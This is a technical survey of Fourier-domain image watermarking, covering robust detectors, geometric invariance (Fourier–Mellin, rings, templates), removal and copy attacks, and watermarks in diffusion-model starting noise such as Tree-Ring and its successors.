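The last term does not depend on the image, so a detector can absorb it into the threshold. For small $\alpha$, the rest is approximately a correlation between the signs $w_i$ and the quantities $(|F_i|/\theta_i)^{\beta_i}$, weighted by $\beta_i$. The better detector therefore still computes a kind of correlation, but it first divides each magnitude by its typical size and raises the result to a power.

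Most of the benefit can come from dividing by the typical size. For $\beta=2$, a common special case, the improved detector scores only about 5% higher than plain correlation if all the coefficients have the same typical size, as in a narrow ring. If half of them are typically four times as large as the rest, as they might be in a band from 20 to 80 cycles, plain correlation loses about 40% of the achievable score. The division removes the natural differences between strong and weak coefficients, which otherwise act as extra noise.

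*Optimal Detector for Multiplicative Watermarks Embedded in the DFT Domain* (Solachidis and Pitas, 2004) takes a similar approach for one-dimensional signals whose neighbouring samples are related, as in a row of pixels, and compares its detector with plain correlation. Barni and colleagues extended their own method to messages of many bits. In one version, described in *Optimum decoding and detection of a multiplicative amplitude encoded watermark* (Barni, Bartolini and colleagues, 2002), the message controls the strength and sign of a pseudorandom sequence.

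All of these detectors need estimates of how the unmarked magnitudes vary, and a blind detector has to make them from an image that may already carry a mark. Barni and colleagues derived the detector in their 2003 paper for unattacked images, so they could only test its performance on attacked images by experiment. Rotation is a particular problem because it moves the marked coefficients to new positions, and a detector that checks the old positions will find no correlation, however good its statistical model.

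## Keeping the mark readable after rotation, scaling and shifting

Even a slight rotation or crop can make a blind detector fail to find the mark. In the 512 × 512 example, rotating the picture by 1° moves a coefficient at radius 80 by 1.4 places, so the detector reads neighbouring coefficients instead, most of which carry no mark. Cropping it to 98% of its width and height moves the same coefficient by 1.6 places. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Watermarking for Images* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2001) cites an older result from pattern recognition that, when a program correlates two copies of an image, a 2% change of scale or a 3.5° rotation lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the match from 30 dB to 3 dB.

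To try every rotation and scale, the detector would have to test about 50,000 combinations. An error of 0.25° moves a coefficient at radius 100 by almost half a grid position, so the tested angles can be at most about half a degree apart. Half a turn is enough because opposite coefficients have equal magnitudes, which leaves 360 angles. Scale needs steps of about 1%, or 139 steps between half size and double size. Shifts need no search because they don't change the magnitudes. A mark in the pixels or the phases would also require a search over 262,144 offsets, for a total of about 13 billion combinations.

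Each extra test also adds a chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 5 standard deviations gives 1 false alarm in 3.5 million for a single test, but up to 1.4% over 50,000 tests. Restoring the original rate requires raising the threshold to about 6.8. The mark in the example scores 20.7, so it would still be detected, but a fainter one might not be. Searching over shear and aspect ratio as well, with a hundred steps for each, would bring the total to 500 million tests.

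Around 2000, researchers worked on three ways to avoid most of this search. One is to write the mark in a representation of the image that rotation and scaling do not change. Another is to give the mark a shape that rotation hardly changes. The third is to add a few strong peaks from which a detector can work out how the image was transformed.

### Invariant domains

O'Ruanaidh and Pun start from the Fourier magnitude, which already ignores shifts, and remove the effects of rotation and scaling from it. Suppose that someone enlarges a picture by a factor $\sigma$, rotates it by an angle $\alpha$ and shifts it. Let $\omega$ and $\varphi$ be the distance and angle of a point in the spectrum. By the properties of the Fourier transform, the new magnitude is

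$$|F'(\omega,\varphi)|=\sigma^2\,|F(\sigma\omega,\ \varphi-\alpha)|$$

The shift has dropped out. The rotation now appears as a subtraction, but the scaling still appears as a multiplication. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the next step replaces the radius with its logarithm, $\rho=\ln\omega$. Writing $G(\rho,\varphi)$ for the magnitude in these log-polar coordinates gives

$$G'(\rho,\varphi)=\sigma^2\,G(\rho+\ln\sigma,\ \varphi-\alpha)$$

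In the log-polar map, rotation becomes a shift along one axis and scaling becomes a shift along the other. Shifts do not change the magnitude of a Fourier transform, so taking the magnitude of a second Fourier transform removes the effect of both. The result is the same for every rotated, resized and shifted copy, except for a factor of $\sigma^2$, which does not affect a comparison of relative sizes. The log-polar mapping followed by a Fourier transform is called the Fourier–Mellin transform.

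The invariance is less exact on a real image. Rotation is a circular shift because the angle axis wraps around, but the radius axis does not wrap, so scaling pushes some of the data off one end and brings new data in at the other.

To embed a mark, a program could go through all of these steps, change the final magnitudes, and then reverse the steps using the phases it had saved. O'Ruanaidh and Pun describe this scheme and its serious practical defects. The points of a log-polar grid do not line up with those of the ordinary grid, so the program has to interpolate in both directions, and the picture loses quality each time. They found that the log-polar map needs at least 512 × 512 samples to recover even a fairly poor image. The damage grows with distance from the centre because the samples are further apart there. With 100 samples around the circle, neighbouring ones are about 6 pixels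 apart at a radius of 100 and about 16 pixels apart at a radius of 250. Interpolation also works best when neighbouring values are similar in size, so it works less well on a typical spectrum, where a few coefficients are far larger than those around them.

Their solution was to send only the mark through the inverse steps:

1. The program writes the message as a two-dimensional spread-spectrum signal and treats it as a set of magnitudes in the invariant domain.
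2. It gives these magnitudes random phases and applies an inverse Fourier transform. The random phases keep the result fairly even, which suits the interpolation in the next step.
3. It maps the result from log-polar coordinates back to the ordinary Fourier grid, where it serves as the magnitudes of the mark.
4. It attaches the phases of the cover image and applies another inverse Fourier transform, which gives a faint pattern of pixels.
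5. It adds this pattern to the cover image.

Interpolation now damages only the mark, and a spread-spectrum mark can tolerate some noise. O'Ruanaidh and Pun use the cover image's phase for the mark because phase largely determines what a picture looks like, so the pattern resembles the picture and is harder to see. This also helps the detector, because a wave added in phase with one already in the image raises that wave's magnitude by the full amount, whereas a wave with a different phase might partly cancel it.

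To test the idea, they hid the 13-character text "The watermark" (104 bits) in a 500 × 480 photograph of a mandrill. They then rotated the photograph by 143° and shrank it to 75% of its width and height. In log-polar coordinates, this shifts the data by 143° along the angle axis and by 0.29 along the log-radius axis. The detector recovered the whole text without the cover image. The mark also survived JPEG compression at quality 75 and could be read from a piece about half the size of the original.

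The test used a single photograph with a mark designed to withstand only rotation and scaling, so it did not cover rotation, scaling and shifting together. O'Ruanaidh and Pun call the mark's resistance to compression and cropping weak. They also saw no obvious way to build a similar invariant for shear or changes of aspect ratio.

### A one-dimensional version

Lin and colleagues thought the difficulty of the Fourier–Mellin scheme had probably discouraged further work on it. They argued that its designers, O'Ruanaidh and Pun, had asked for more than they needed by wanting a representation from which they could rebuild the image. Telling watermarks apart takes far less information than telling images apart, so Lin and colleagues reduced the image to a short list of numbers.

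The detector takes the log-polar magnitudes and adds up their logarithms along each direction:

$$g(\varphi)=\sum_{j}\ln|F(\rho_j,\varphi)|$$

It leaves out the lowest and highest frequencies, then adds the values for directions 90° apart, which gives a list of 90 numbers, one per degree. Shifting the picture does not affect the list. Scaling changes the list's overall strength but not its shape, and the score, a correlation coefficient, depends only on shape. Rotating the picture moves the numbers around the list, so the detector tries all 90 positions, instead of the 50,000 combinations above, and keeps the best score.

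Adding perpendicular directions makes the mark easier to hide. A photograph of tall buildings has much more energy in horizontal frequencies than in vertical ones, so a change that would be visible in one direction can be made in the other.

To embed a mark, the program computes the list for the cover image, mixes it with the watermark, and adjusts the magnitudes until the image produces the mixed list. Inverting the log-polar map exactly is unstable, so the program inverts it approximately and repeats the step, usually three or four times.

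The image's rectangular frame caused two problems. The DFT treats an image as one tile in an endless pattern, and the jumps in brightness between tiles produce a strong horizontal and vertical cross in the spectrum. When someone rotates a picture and crops it back to a rectangle, the rest of the spectrum turns but the cross stays upright. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore the 16 numbers around the highest peak, which leaves 74. The tiling grid also does not turn with the picture, so the DFT of a rotated image is not exactly the rotated DFT of the original. Padding the image with black before the transform reduces this error.

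Their tests were much larger than those of O'Ruanaidh and Pun. They ran the detector on 10,000 unmarked images with ten different watermarks. Most scores fell between 0.2 and 0.4, well above zero because each was the best of 90 attempts, and the highest was 0.55. To measure robustness, they marked 2,000 images and rotated them by 4°, 8°, 30° and 45°. In one version, they surrounded each picture with grey so that rotation cut off only unmarked padding. Rotation then had very little effect at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, but it lowered detection more at lower rates. In the version where rotation cut off part of the picture, detection fell considerably.

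The same pattern appeared with enlargements of 5% to 20%, while shrinking by the same amounts did little harm. Shifts made a negligible difference apart from the cropping that came with them. Cropping is therefore the main weakness of the method, and Lin and colleagues had taken no steps against it. Their detector also checks only whether a given watermark is present and does not read a message.

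### Rings and sectors

A ring centred on the origin of the spectrum stays in place when the image rotates. In *A Holographic Transform*, Bruckstein and Richardson (1998) used this to store one bit per ring, multiplying every magnitude in the ring by $1+\epsilon$ to write a 0 and by $1-\epsilon$ to write a 1. If the ring is uniform, the detector doesn't need to search over angles. The method has limited capacity because each bit takes up a whole ring of coefficients. Tree-Ring watermarks, designed later for AI-generated images, also use rings.

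*Circularly symmetric watermark embedding in 2-D DFT domain* (Solachidis and Pitas, 2001) puts more information into a ring by dividing it into sectors. A private key gives each sector a sign, and the program raises the magnitudes in positive sectors and lowers them in negative ones. Opposite sectors must have the same sign because the magnitude spectrum of a real image is symmetric. The detector rebuilds the pattern from the key and correlates it with the magnitudes, without using the cover image.

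A pattern of broad sectors tolerates small rotations. If each sector is 10° wide and the image turns by 2°, 80% of each sector still overlaps its original position. The other 20% falls on a neighbouring sector whose sign is equally likely to match or differ, so on average the score falls to about 80% of its full value. A mark that gives each coefficient its own sign would be lost under the same rotation. For larger rotations, the detector can try angles 5° apart, one of which will be within 2.5° of the true rotation. This takes 36 trials instead of 360.

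However, broad sectors make the pattern easier to guess. Half a ring contains 18 sectors of 10°, which allow only 262,144 combinations of signs. Dividing the ring into five narrower ones gives 90 cells and about $10^{27}$ combinations, but narrower rings tolerate less change of scale. Broad sectors also average out image noise less well than signs that vary from one coefficient to the next, because neighbouring coefficients in a photograph tend to be strong or weak together. In a picture of tall buildings, for example, all the coefficients in one sector may be large.

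Solachidis and Pitas report that the mark survived JPEG compression, filtering, added noise, scaling, shifting, cropping, rotation, and printing and rescanning. In *Dayanıklı Sayısal Resim Damgalama*, Chouse and Albayrak also use a circularly symmetric mark in the middle frequencies, but embed it with the multiplicative rule to make it less visible.

A ring can also carry a message if the designer drops the broad sectors. Kesidis and Gatos (2007), in *A Robust Image Watermarking Technique Based on Spectrum Analysis and Pseudorandom Sequences*, list a ring's coefficients in order of angle, so that rotating the image shifts the list. They write each message bit into its own stretch of the list, as a pseudorandom sequence for a 0 or its opposite for a 1. The detector tries every shift, keeps the one that correlates best, and reads the bits one by one.

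They hid 64 bits in two 512 × 512 photographs, Lena and a baboon. The results show how much depends on the picture:

| Change to the image | Bits correct, Lena | Bits correct, baboon |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | 97% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 30 | 91% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 61% | 94% |
| Cropping to 70% | 98% | 100% |
| Cropping to 50% | 91% | 84% |

The number of coefficients per bit also affects robustness. In another experiment, Kesidis and Gatos hid 96 bits in a ring at higher frequencies. After JPEG compression at quality 70, the detector read 75% of the bits correctly when each was spread over six coefficients, but only 65% with four. Using fewer coefficients per bit leaves more of them unused, which makes the mark harder to locate without the key, so they had to trade security against robustness.

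The mark also survived severe stretching. When Kesidis and Gatos resized the Lena image to 60% of its original size in one direction and 180% in the other, the detector still read 61 of the 64 bits. DFT indices do not change when the frame stretches with the picture, so this result is less surprising than it looks. Lin and colleagues object to counting such cases as robustness to scaling, arguing that a detector that can simply restore the standard size never faces a change of scale. They think a fair test involves printing, cropping and scanning the picture, so that its new dimensions do not reveal the scale. Kesidis and Gatos give no figures for rotated images, although their search over shifts is meant to handle rotation.

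### Templates

Shear and stretching turn a ring into an ellipse. Neither rings nor the Fourier–Mellin method can handle these changes in general, but a template can. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira had already used an invisible template to reverse geometric changes. The early templates were random arrangements of peaks that detectors matched in log-polar coordinates, which works only for rotation and scaling. In *Robust template matching for affine resistant image watermarks*, Pereira and Pun (2000) arranged the peaks so that a detector could recover any linear transformation, meaning any combination of rotation, scaling, stretching and shear.

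Such a transformation moves the pixel at position $x$ to $Tx$, where $T$ is a 2 × 2 matrix. A wave with frequency $k$ depends on position only through the product $k\cdot x$. For the wave to keep its place in the picture, that product must not change, so the frequency has to become

$$k'=(T^{-1})^{\mathsf T}k$$

The rotation and scaling properties of the DFT are special cases of this rule. For a shear that moves each pixel along the first axis by 5% of its position on the second, with

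$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.05\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the coefficient at (80, 0) moves to (80, −4).

Pereira and Pun place 14 peaks in the spectrum, seven on each of two lines through the origin. The key determines the angles of the lines and the distances of the peaks along them. A linear transformation takes a line through the origin to another line through the origin and multiplies all distances along it by the same factor. Each line therefore gives two numbers, its new angle and its stretch factor, so two lines give four numbers, as many as the matrix has entries. The remaining peaks help the detector to recognise the lines and average out errors.

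The strength of each peak equals the local average magnitude plus two standard deviations. With the magnitudes assumed for the 512 × 512 example, that is 80,000, compared with an average of 40,000. A single peak of this size proves little. If the magnitudes follow a Rayleigh distribution, a common model for them, about 370 of the 10,000 pairs in the ring are at least as strong in an unmarked picture. The detector has to recognise the peaks by their arrangement:

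1. It fades the image towards its edges, which suppresses the cross that the frame would otherwise produce, pads it to 1024 × 1024 pixels and computes the DFT.
2. It finds all the local peaks and sorts them into narrow bins by angle. The peaks of one template line should all fall in one bin.
3. For each bin and each template line, it looks for a stretch factor between 0.5 and 2 at which enough of the peaks match. It does not have to try every factor, because dividing the radius of an observed peak by that of a template peak gives a candidate. Forty peaks in a bin and seven in the template give at most 280 candidates.
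4. It takes every pair of bins in which one matches the first template line and the other matches the second. It discards a pair if the angle between the lines has changed too much. For each remaining pair, it computes the matrix that fits the peaks with the smallest squared error.
5. It repeats the fit with 180° added to one line's angles. The detector uses only half of the spectrum, and after a large rotation one line may have left that half while its mirror image has entered it.
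6. It keeps the matrix with the smallest error. If the error is below a threshold, the image contains a template, and the detector goes on to read the message.

The message has about 60 bits, which an error-correcting code expands to 72. The key chooses a position in the middle frequencies for each coded bit. The program then adjusts the magnitude there and the magnitude 90° away so that their difference is

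$$|F(x_i,y_i)|-|F(y_i,-x_i)|=k_w m_i$$

where $m_i$ is +1 or −1 and $k_w$ is the strength of the mark. As in the scheme of Cedillo-Hernandez and colleagues, the bit depends on which magnitude is larger. For example, if the two magnitudes are 41,000 and 38,000 and $k_w$ is 10,000, the program can write a +1 by changing them to 44,500 and 34,500. Both coefficients are at the same distance from the origin, so the natural fall in magnitude at higher frequencies affects them equally.

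To read the bits, the detector applies the fitted matrix to the keyed positions and reads the magnitudes at the new positions, interpolating where they fall between grid points. It does not need to straighten the image first.

Pereira and Pun tested the method with StirMark, a standard program that applies a series of attacks to marked images. They used three photographs with a PSNR of about 38 dB and counted a test as passed only if the detector decoded the message correctly. The detector passed every rotation and shear test, both with and without JPEG compression at quality 90. It also passed when the program cropped away up to half of the picture, but failed at 75%. It handled scales from 0.75 to 1.5, but failed on all three pictures at half size and on one at double size. With JPEG compression alone, it decoded the message at quality 75 and above but not at 60 or below.

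Two commercial products, Digimarc and SureSign, did better than the template on cropping but failed some of the rotations, and they read the mark after shearing only when the shear was small. The template's advantage was therefore in the geometric changes it was designed to handle. The tests used three photographs, which are too few to estimate failure rates.

The template can also be used to test whether an image carries a mark. It concentrates much of its energy in a few coefficients, so it can survive when the message does not. Pereira and Pun found no false alarms in several unmarked images, but they set the threshold by experiment and had no statistical model for calculating how confident the owner should be in a match. A correlation detector with a well-understood score is better in this respect.

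### What each approach can recover

The schemes differ most in how much the detector must know or find out before it can read the mark.

| Scheme | Geometric changes | Payload | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Ruanaidh and Pun | Rotation and scaling in the test, shifting in theory | 104 bits | Interpolation damages the mark |
| Lin and colleagues | Rotation, scaling and shifting, but weak against cropping | Presence of one mark | 90 comparisons, repeated embedding |
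| Solachidis and Pitas | Rotation, scaling, shifting and cropping | Presence of a keyed mark | Large rotations need a search |
| Pereira and Pun | Any linear transformation, and shifting | About 60 bits | Extra peaks, and two steps that can each fail |

The payloads are not directly comparable because the researchers used different pictures, watermark strengths and attacks. O'Ruanaidh and Pun's 104 bits come from one successful demonstration, while Pereira and Pun's 60 bits had to survive a whole benchmark. The template has the best evidence for an owner who expects people to print, scan and stretch the pictures. To check only whether a known mark is present, the method of Lin and colleagues is simpler, and its false alarms have been measured most thoroughly.

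Lin and colleagues object that a template's extra peaks reduce image quality and that an attacker may find the template. The loss of quality is small in the 512 × 512 example, where raising 14 pairs of coefficients from 40,000 to 80,000 adds 0.65 to a mean squared error of 5 and lowers the PSNR by about half a decibel. The risk that an attacker finds the template is more serious.

None of these methods deals with distortions that vary across the image. StirMark can bend an image slightly and at random, as if it were printed on a sheet that stretched unevenly. No single matrix describes the result, and the template method failed this test on every picture. Digimarc had some success, but Pereira and Pun knew of no method that survived the test reliably. In *Still Image Watermarking Robust to Local Geometric Distortions*, Dugelay, Roche and colleagues note that most countermeasures address only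 changes that affect the whole image in the same way. Dugelay and colleagues instead add known bits to the message to help the detector realign with the mark after local distortions.

### Marks that show in the spectrum

A mark that is invisible in a picture may be easy to see in the picture's spectrum. Peaks and rings are particularly visible there because they have the regular shapes and concentrated energy that a detector needs to find them at an unknown angle or scale.

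Uniform rings can be detectable even in a single image. The ring between 60 and 100 cycles contains about 10,000 pairs of coefficients. If their magnitudes vary independently, with a standard deviation of half the average, the ring's average magnitude has a standard error of 0.5%. Magnitudes normally fall smoothly with frequency, so a ring that is 5% too strong or too weak would appear as a step about ten times that error. Anyone who plots average magnitude against radius could notice the step without the key.

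Template peaks are hard to pick out from a single image because hundreds of natural coefficients are just as strong. But if an owner uses the same template in many images, the peaks stay in the same places while the natural variation changes from image to image. Lin and colleagues point out that people who compare several marked images may discover the shared pattern and remove it from all of them. Averaging the spectra of 100 images, after adjusting each for its local average, shrinks the natural variation by a factor of ten, so a peak that was two standard deviations high in one image becomes about twenty standard deviations high. Without the template, the detector can no longer work out how someone has rotated or stretched the picture, even if the message is intact.

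Using a different key for each image would prevent this kind of averaging, but a blind detector, which isn't given the image's key, might then have to try every key's template. With a thousand possible keys, it would have to run the matching procedure up to a thousand times.

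## How Fourier watermarks are removed or forged

In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (2001), Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector can no longer use the mark and the picture still looks good. An attacker therefore doesn't have to erase the mark completely, and a watermark's strength depends on how much the attacker must damage the picture to make the mark unusable.

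### Filtering, compression and misalignment

Blurring shrinks a mark, but it also shrinks the picture's natural variation at the same frequencies, so the mark can remain detectable. In the 512 × 512 example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels shrinks the coefficients in the marked ring to about 15% of their size, but a detector that measures the variation in the blurred image still gets a score of about 18, down from 20.7. JPEG compression does more harm because it rounds each DCT coefficient to a whole number of steps, and a change much smaller than one step tends to disappear. The steps are usually larger at high frequencies.

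By 2001, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues regarded the problems of rotation, scaling and shear as more or less solved, but random local bending still defeated most commercial products. They also thought that templates had created a new weakness, because an attacker can find peaks in the spectrum, smooth them away and then rotate the picture. In the example, about 370 natural peaks are as strong as the 14 template peaks. An attacker who can't tell them apart and flattens them all lowers the PSNR to about 35 dB, which is a real loss of quality but may be acceptable to the attacker.

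### Estimating the mark and subtracting it

To a denoising program, a watermark is noise. The attacker filters the marked image $y$, takes whatever the filter removed as an estimate $\hat w$ of the mark, and subtracts it:

$$y'=y-\gamma\,\hat w$$

The attack doesn't require the key, and with $\gamma=1$ it is ordinary denoising. A larger $\gamma$ damages the picture more but can reduce the detector's correlation to zero.

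The best defence is to make the mark's power spectrum proportional to the image's. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues cite a proof that this makes the mark hardest to estimate, in an idealised model with normally distributed signals. The best estimate is then a faint copy of the marked image, so subtracting enough of it to cancel the mark also cancels the image. Within its ring, the example mark nearly meets this condition. A simple filter could cancel it only by wiping out the whole ring, which would lower the PSNR to about 20 dB. Filters that adapt to local texture can do better, particularly in smooth areas such as a clear sky, where there is little texture to mask the mark.

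Averaging is more powerful and takes two forms. If ten customers hold copies of the same picture with different marks, averaging the copies leaves the picture intact and reduces each mark to a tenth of its strength. The score in the example would fall from 20.7 to 2.1, well below a threshold of 5. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues likewise estimate that about ten copies can be enough to remove the mark. Cox's group found that five copies were not enough, but their detector had the cover image.

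In the other form, the attacker averages the spectra of different pictures that carry the same mark. A hundred pictures are enough to expose the mark in the example, just as they can expose a reused template. The attacker can then remove the mark from any of the owner's pictures, or add it to a picture the owner has never seen.

### The copy attack

A forger can copy a watermark from a single marked image to another image. *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) describes a method that filters the marked image to estimate the watermark, adapts the estimate to the new image so that it stays invisible, and adds it. The method requires neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking algorithm. Kutter and colleagues tried it on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective.

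The attack leaves the original mark in place and readable, so robustness does not protect against this. If anyone can transfer a photographer's mark to a picture she did not take, finding the mark is no longer evidence that a picture is hers. The same applies to a mark meant to certify a picture as genuine.

Voloshynovskiy and colleagues say the attack works mainly on additive marks. Some other schemes write a bit by rounding image values to one of two sets of levels, and a pattern copied from one picture is very unlikely to move another picture's values to the right levels. The researchers suggest making the mark depend on the picture.

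A mark in Fourier magnitudes depends partly on the picture, because the waves it adds have the phases of the cover image. In a different picture the existing waves have other phases, so a copied wave is as likely to lower a magnitude as to raise it, and the correlation stays near zero on average. Copying the pixel pattern should therefore fail against the mark in the example. Copying the changes in magnitude would work, but the attacker would first have to estimate them, which is difficult from one image but easy from a hundred.

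### Tree-Ring: a mark in the starting noise

Image generators gave designers a new place to put a watermark. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, does this on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In common versions of the model, the latent for a 512 × 512 image is a 64 × 64 grid with four channels.

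*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the mark in the noise from which the model generates a picture. The method takes the Fourier transform of the noise, overwrites a disc of low frequencies of radius 10 with a secret key $k$, then inverts the transform and generates the picture as usual. In the main version, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with one constant value from a normal distribution. The mark affects details such as the layout of the scene, but the result looks like any other picture the model might have produced, and there is no unmarked original to compare it with.

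To read the mark, the detector has to recover the starting noise, so it runs the generator backwards. This is possible with DDIM, a sampling method that adds no new randomness along the way. At each step $t$ the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current latent $x_t$, which also gives an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture. The detector mixes them again with slightly more noise:

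$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon(x_t)$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is a known schedule that falls as the noise increases. The inversion is approximate because it assumes that neighbouring steps change the latent by about the same amount. The detector doesn't know the prompt either, so it uses an empty one. It then takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise $x'_T$ and measures its average distance from the key over the set $M$ of marked coefficients:

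$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\bigl|k_i-\mathcal F(x'_T)_i\bigr|$$

A small distance means the image carries the mark. Wen and colleagues also derive the probability that an unmarked image would match the key this well by chance, assuming its recovered noise is normally distributed.

They compared rings with two other keys, one made of zeros and one with an independent random value for each coefficient. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a marked image matches the key better than an unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

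| Key | Rotation by 75° | JPEG at quality 25 | Added noise | Average, including unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.963 |
| Random values | 0.486 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.918 |
| Rings | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

The average AUC of 0.975 overstates how well the mark would work in use. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the detector found only 69% of the ring-marked images on average. The rotation result may also be fragile. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reproduced the original figures for unaltered images but got an AUC of 0.463 after rotation.

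Shifting the image can also disrupt detection, because the detector compares complex values, including their phase, rather than just magnitudes. Moving the image by 8 pixels moves the latent by one cell, which changes the phase of a coefficient at radius 10 by up to 56°. *MarkCleaner* (2026) derives this effect mathematically. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues found in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that a shift of a few pixels was enough to disrupt Tree-Ring marks.

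Reusing one key also exposes Tree-Ring to averaging attacks. In *PP-Mark* (2026), the detection rate, at a 1% false-alarm rate, fell to 19% after an attack that averaged 10 marked images, and to 2% with 100. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that an attacker can use the same kind of average to forge the watermark, even without unmarked versions of the same pictures.

### Repairing the symmetry

Tree-Ring also has a mathematical flaw in that its ring pattern is not conjugate-symmetric, so the inverse transform produces imaginary parts, which the program discards. Discarding them replaces each Fourier coefficient with the average of itself and the conjugate of its mirror coefficient. If a ring has the value $3+4j$ everywhere, each of its coefficients becomes the average of $3+4j$ and $3-4j$, which is 3. The imaginary half of the key is lost before the model starts to generate the picture,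 but the detector still compares the result with $3+4j$.

Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, fixed this by choosing one half of the spectrum freely and filling in the other half with conjugates. They also wrote the mark only into the central 44 × 44 cells of the latent, so that cropping the edges damages it less. They call the repaired rings HSTR. Their second design, HSQR, replaces the rings with a QR code that holds up to 72 bits. Half of the code is stored in the real parts and half in the imaginary parts.

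The tests used 1,000 marked images, both unaltered and under eleven attacks, including compression, noise, cropping and regeneration. Verification is the share of marked images that the detector found at a false alarm rate of 1%. Identification is the share for which it picked the right key out of 2,048. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real photographs, and lower is better. RingID is an earlier successor to Tree-Ring with stronger rings.

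| Mark | Verification | Identification | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 65.5% | 11.4% | 26.4 |
| RingID | 99.7% | 96.4% | 27.1 |
| HSTR | 97.1% | 88.9% | 25.1 |
| HSQR | 99.7% | 98.5% | 24.9 |

RingID's strong rings sometimes show up as faint circles in the picture. HSQR detected marks equally well without that cost.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from symmetry. When Lee and Cho had the Tree-Ring detector ignore the missing imaginary parts, identification rose from 11% to 42% with no change to the mark. HSTR reached 78% using only the real parts and 89% using both, so the recovered half of the key is clearly useful. But the step from 42% to 78% combines symmetry with the move to the centre of the latent, and Lee and Cho (2026) acknowledge in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* that their comparison does not separate the two. The eleven attacks also did not include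 rotation, which the rings were meant to withstand, and a QR code lacks the rings' circular symmetry.

### Regeneration

The strongest general attack uses a generative model, the same technology that image generators use. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes encoding the marked image, adding random noise to the encoding, and having a generative model reconstruct a clean picture from it. The noise overwhelms the mark, and the model fills in plausible detail from what it has learned about images in general.

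They also prove a limit on every possible detector. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the change that the mark makes to the image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), $L$ the factor by which the encoding stretches or shrinks that change, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the added noise. For a detector with false-alarm rate $p$,

$$\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-p)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

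where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The idea is that the encodings of the marked and unmarked image are two points a distance of at most $L\Delta$ apart. Once the noise is about as large as that distance, nobody can tell which point a noisy sample came from, and no later processing can restore the lost information. In one of their checks $L\Delta/\sigma$ was 0.86, so a detector with 1% false alarms must miss at least 93% of the marked images.

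The theorem does not guarantee that the picture survives. In the 512 × 512 example, $\Delta$ is about 1,145 grey levels, and adding that much noise to every pixel would leave nothing to reconstruct. The bound is this high because it covers even a detector that has the cover image and knows the exact mark. A blind detector fails at much lower noise, and an encoder can discard much of a faint mark before any noise is added. Zhao and colleagues prove separately that if the model can restore a noisy unmarked picture, it can restore the marked one nearly as well.

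In tests on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, the attack removed more than 99% of the faint marks made by three schemes, one based on wavelets and the DCT and two on neural networks. Only heavy noise removed the marks of a fourth scheme, StegaStamp, which changes the picture far more. Its marked photographs were visibly blurred and had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, compared with 39 to 42 dB for the others.

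A 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tested removal on a larger scale. According to Ding, An and colleagues, in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions, and the top five teams removed the mark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping the quality high. The competition had two tracks with 300 images each. In the first, the teams knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the second they knew nothing about it. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, left 3.7% and 4.3% of the marks detectable in the two tracks, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the second track, they sorted the images by eye and found circles in the Fourier magnitudes of one group and squares in those of another. These shapes revealed something about the mark, as rings and templates in the spectrum can.

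### What survives, and at what cost

Marks in the starting noise generally survive regeneration better than faint changes to pixels, because they help determine the picture's content, which the attacker wants to keep. In Lee and Cho's tests, detection after regeneration with a diffusion model was 100% for HSQR and 99.7% for HSTR, but only 54% for Tree-Ring. *PP-Mark* reports 93% to 95% for Tree-Ring, so Tree-Ring's robustness evidently depends on the settings. In the same *PP-Mark* tests, detection fell to 4% or less for Stable Signature, which trains the image decoder to add a mark to the pixels.

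The main drawbacks of a starting-noise mark are that it works only for generated pictures and that only someone with the model can read it. Reading takes about 4 seconds per image. ZoDiac can add such a mark to an existing picture, but this takes about 7 minutes per image.

*PhaseMark* (2026) describes a compromise that encodes an existing picture as a latent, writes the message into the phases of middle-frequency Fourier coefficients, restores conjugate symmetry and decodes the result. Embedding takes 0.14 seconds and reading takes 0.05. After regeneration, the detector found 99.8% of the marks from the strongest version. That version has a PSNR of 31.7 dB, so a typical pixel value changes by 6.6 levels, three times as much as in the 512 × 512 example. A weaker version reaches 34.2 dB, but its overall identification rate is 81.6%, compared with 98.8% for the strongest. Lee and Cho, who designed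 PhaseMark, HSTR and HSQR, got the best results in their comparison from Gaussian Shading, which hides bits in the starting noise without using Fourier coefficients.

Larger independent tests are beginning to appear. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) ran 34 attacks on 32 watermarks, including Tree-Ring and a circular DFT mark, and processed more than 2.8 million images. It found that some marks withstand ordinary distortions but are highly vulnerable to a second watermark embedded on top.

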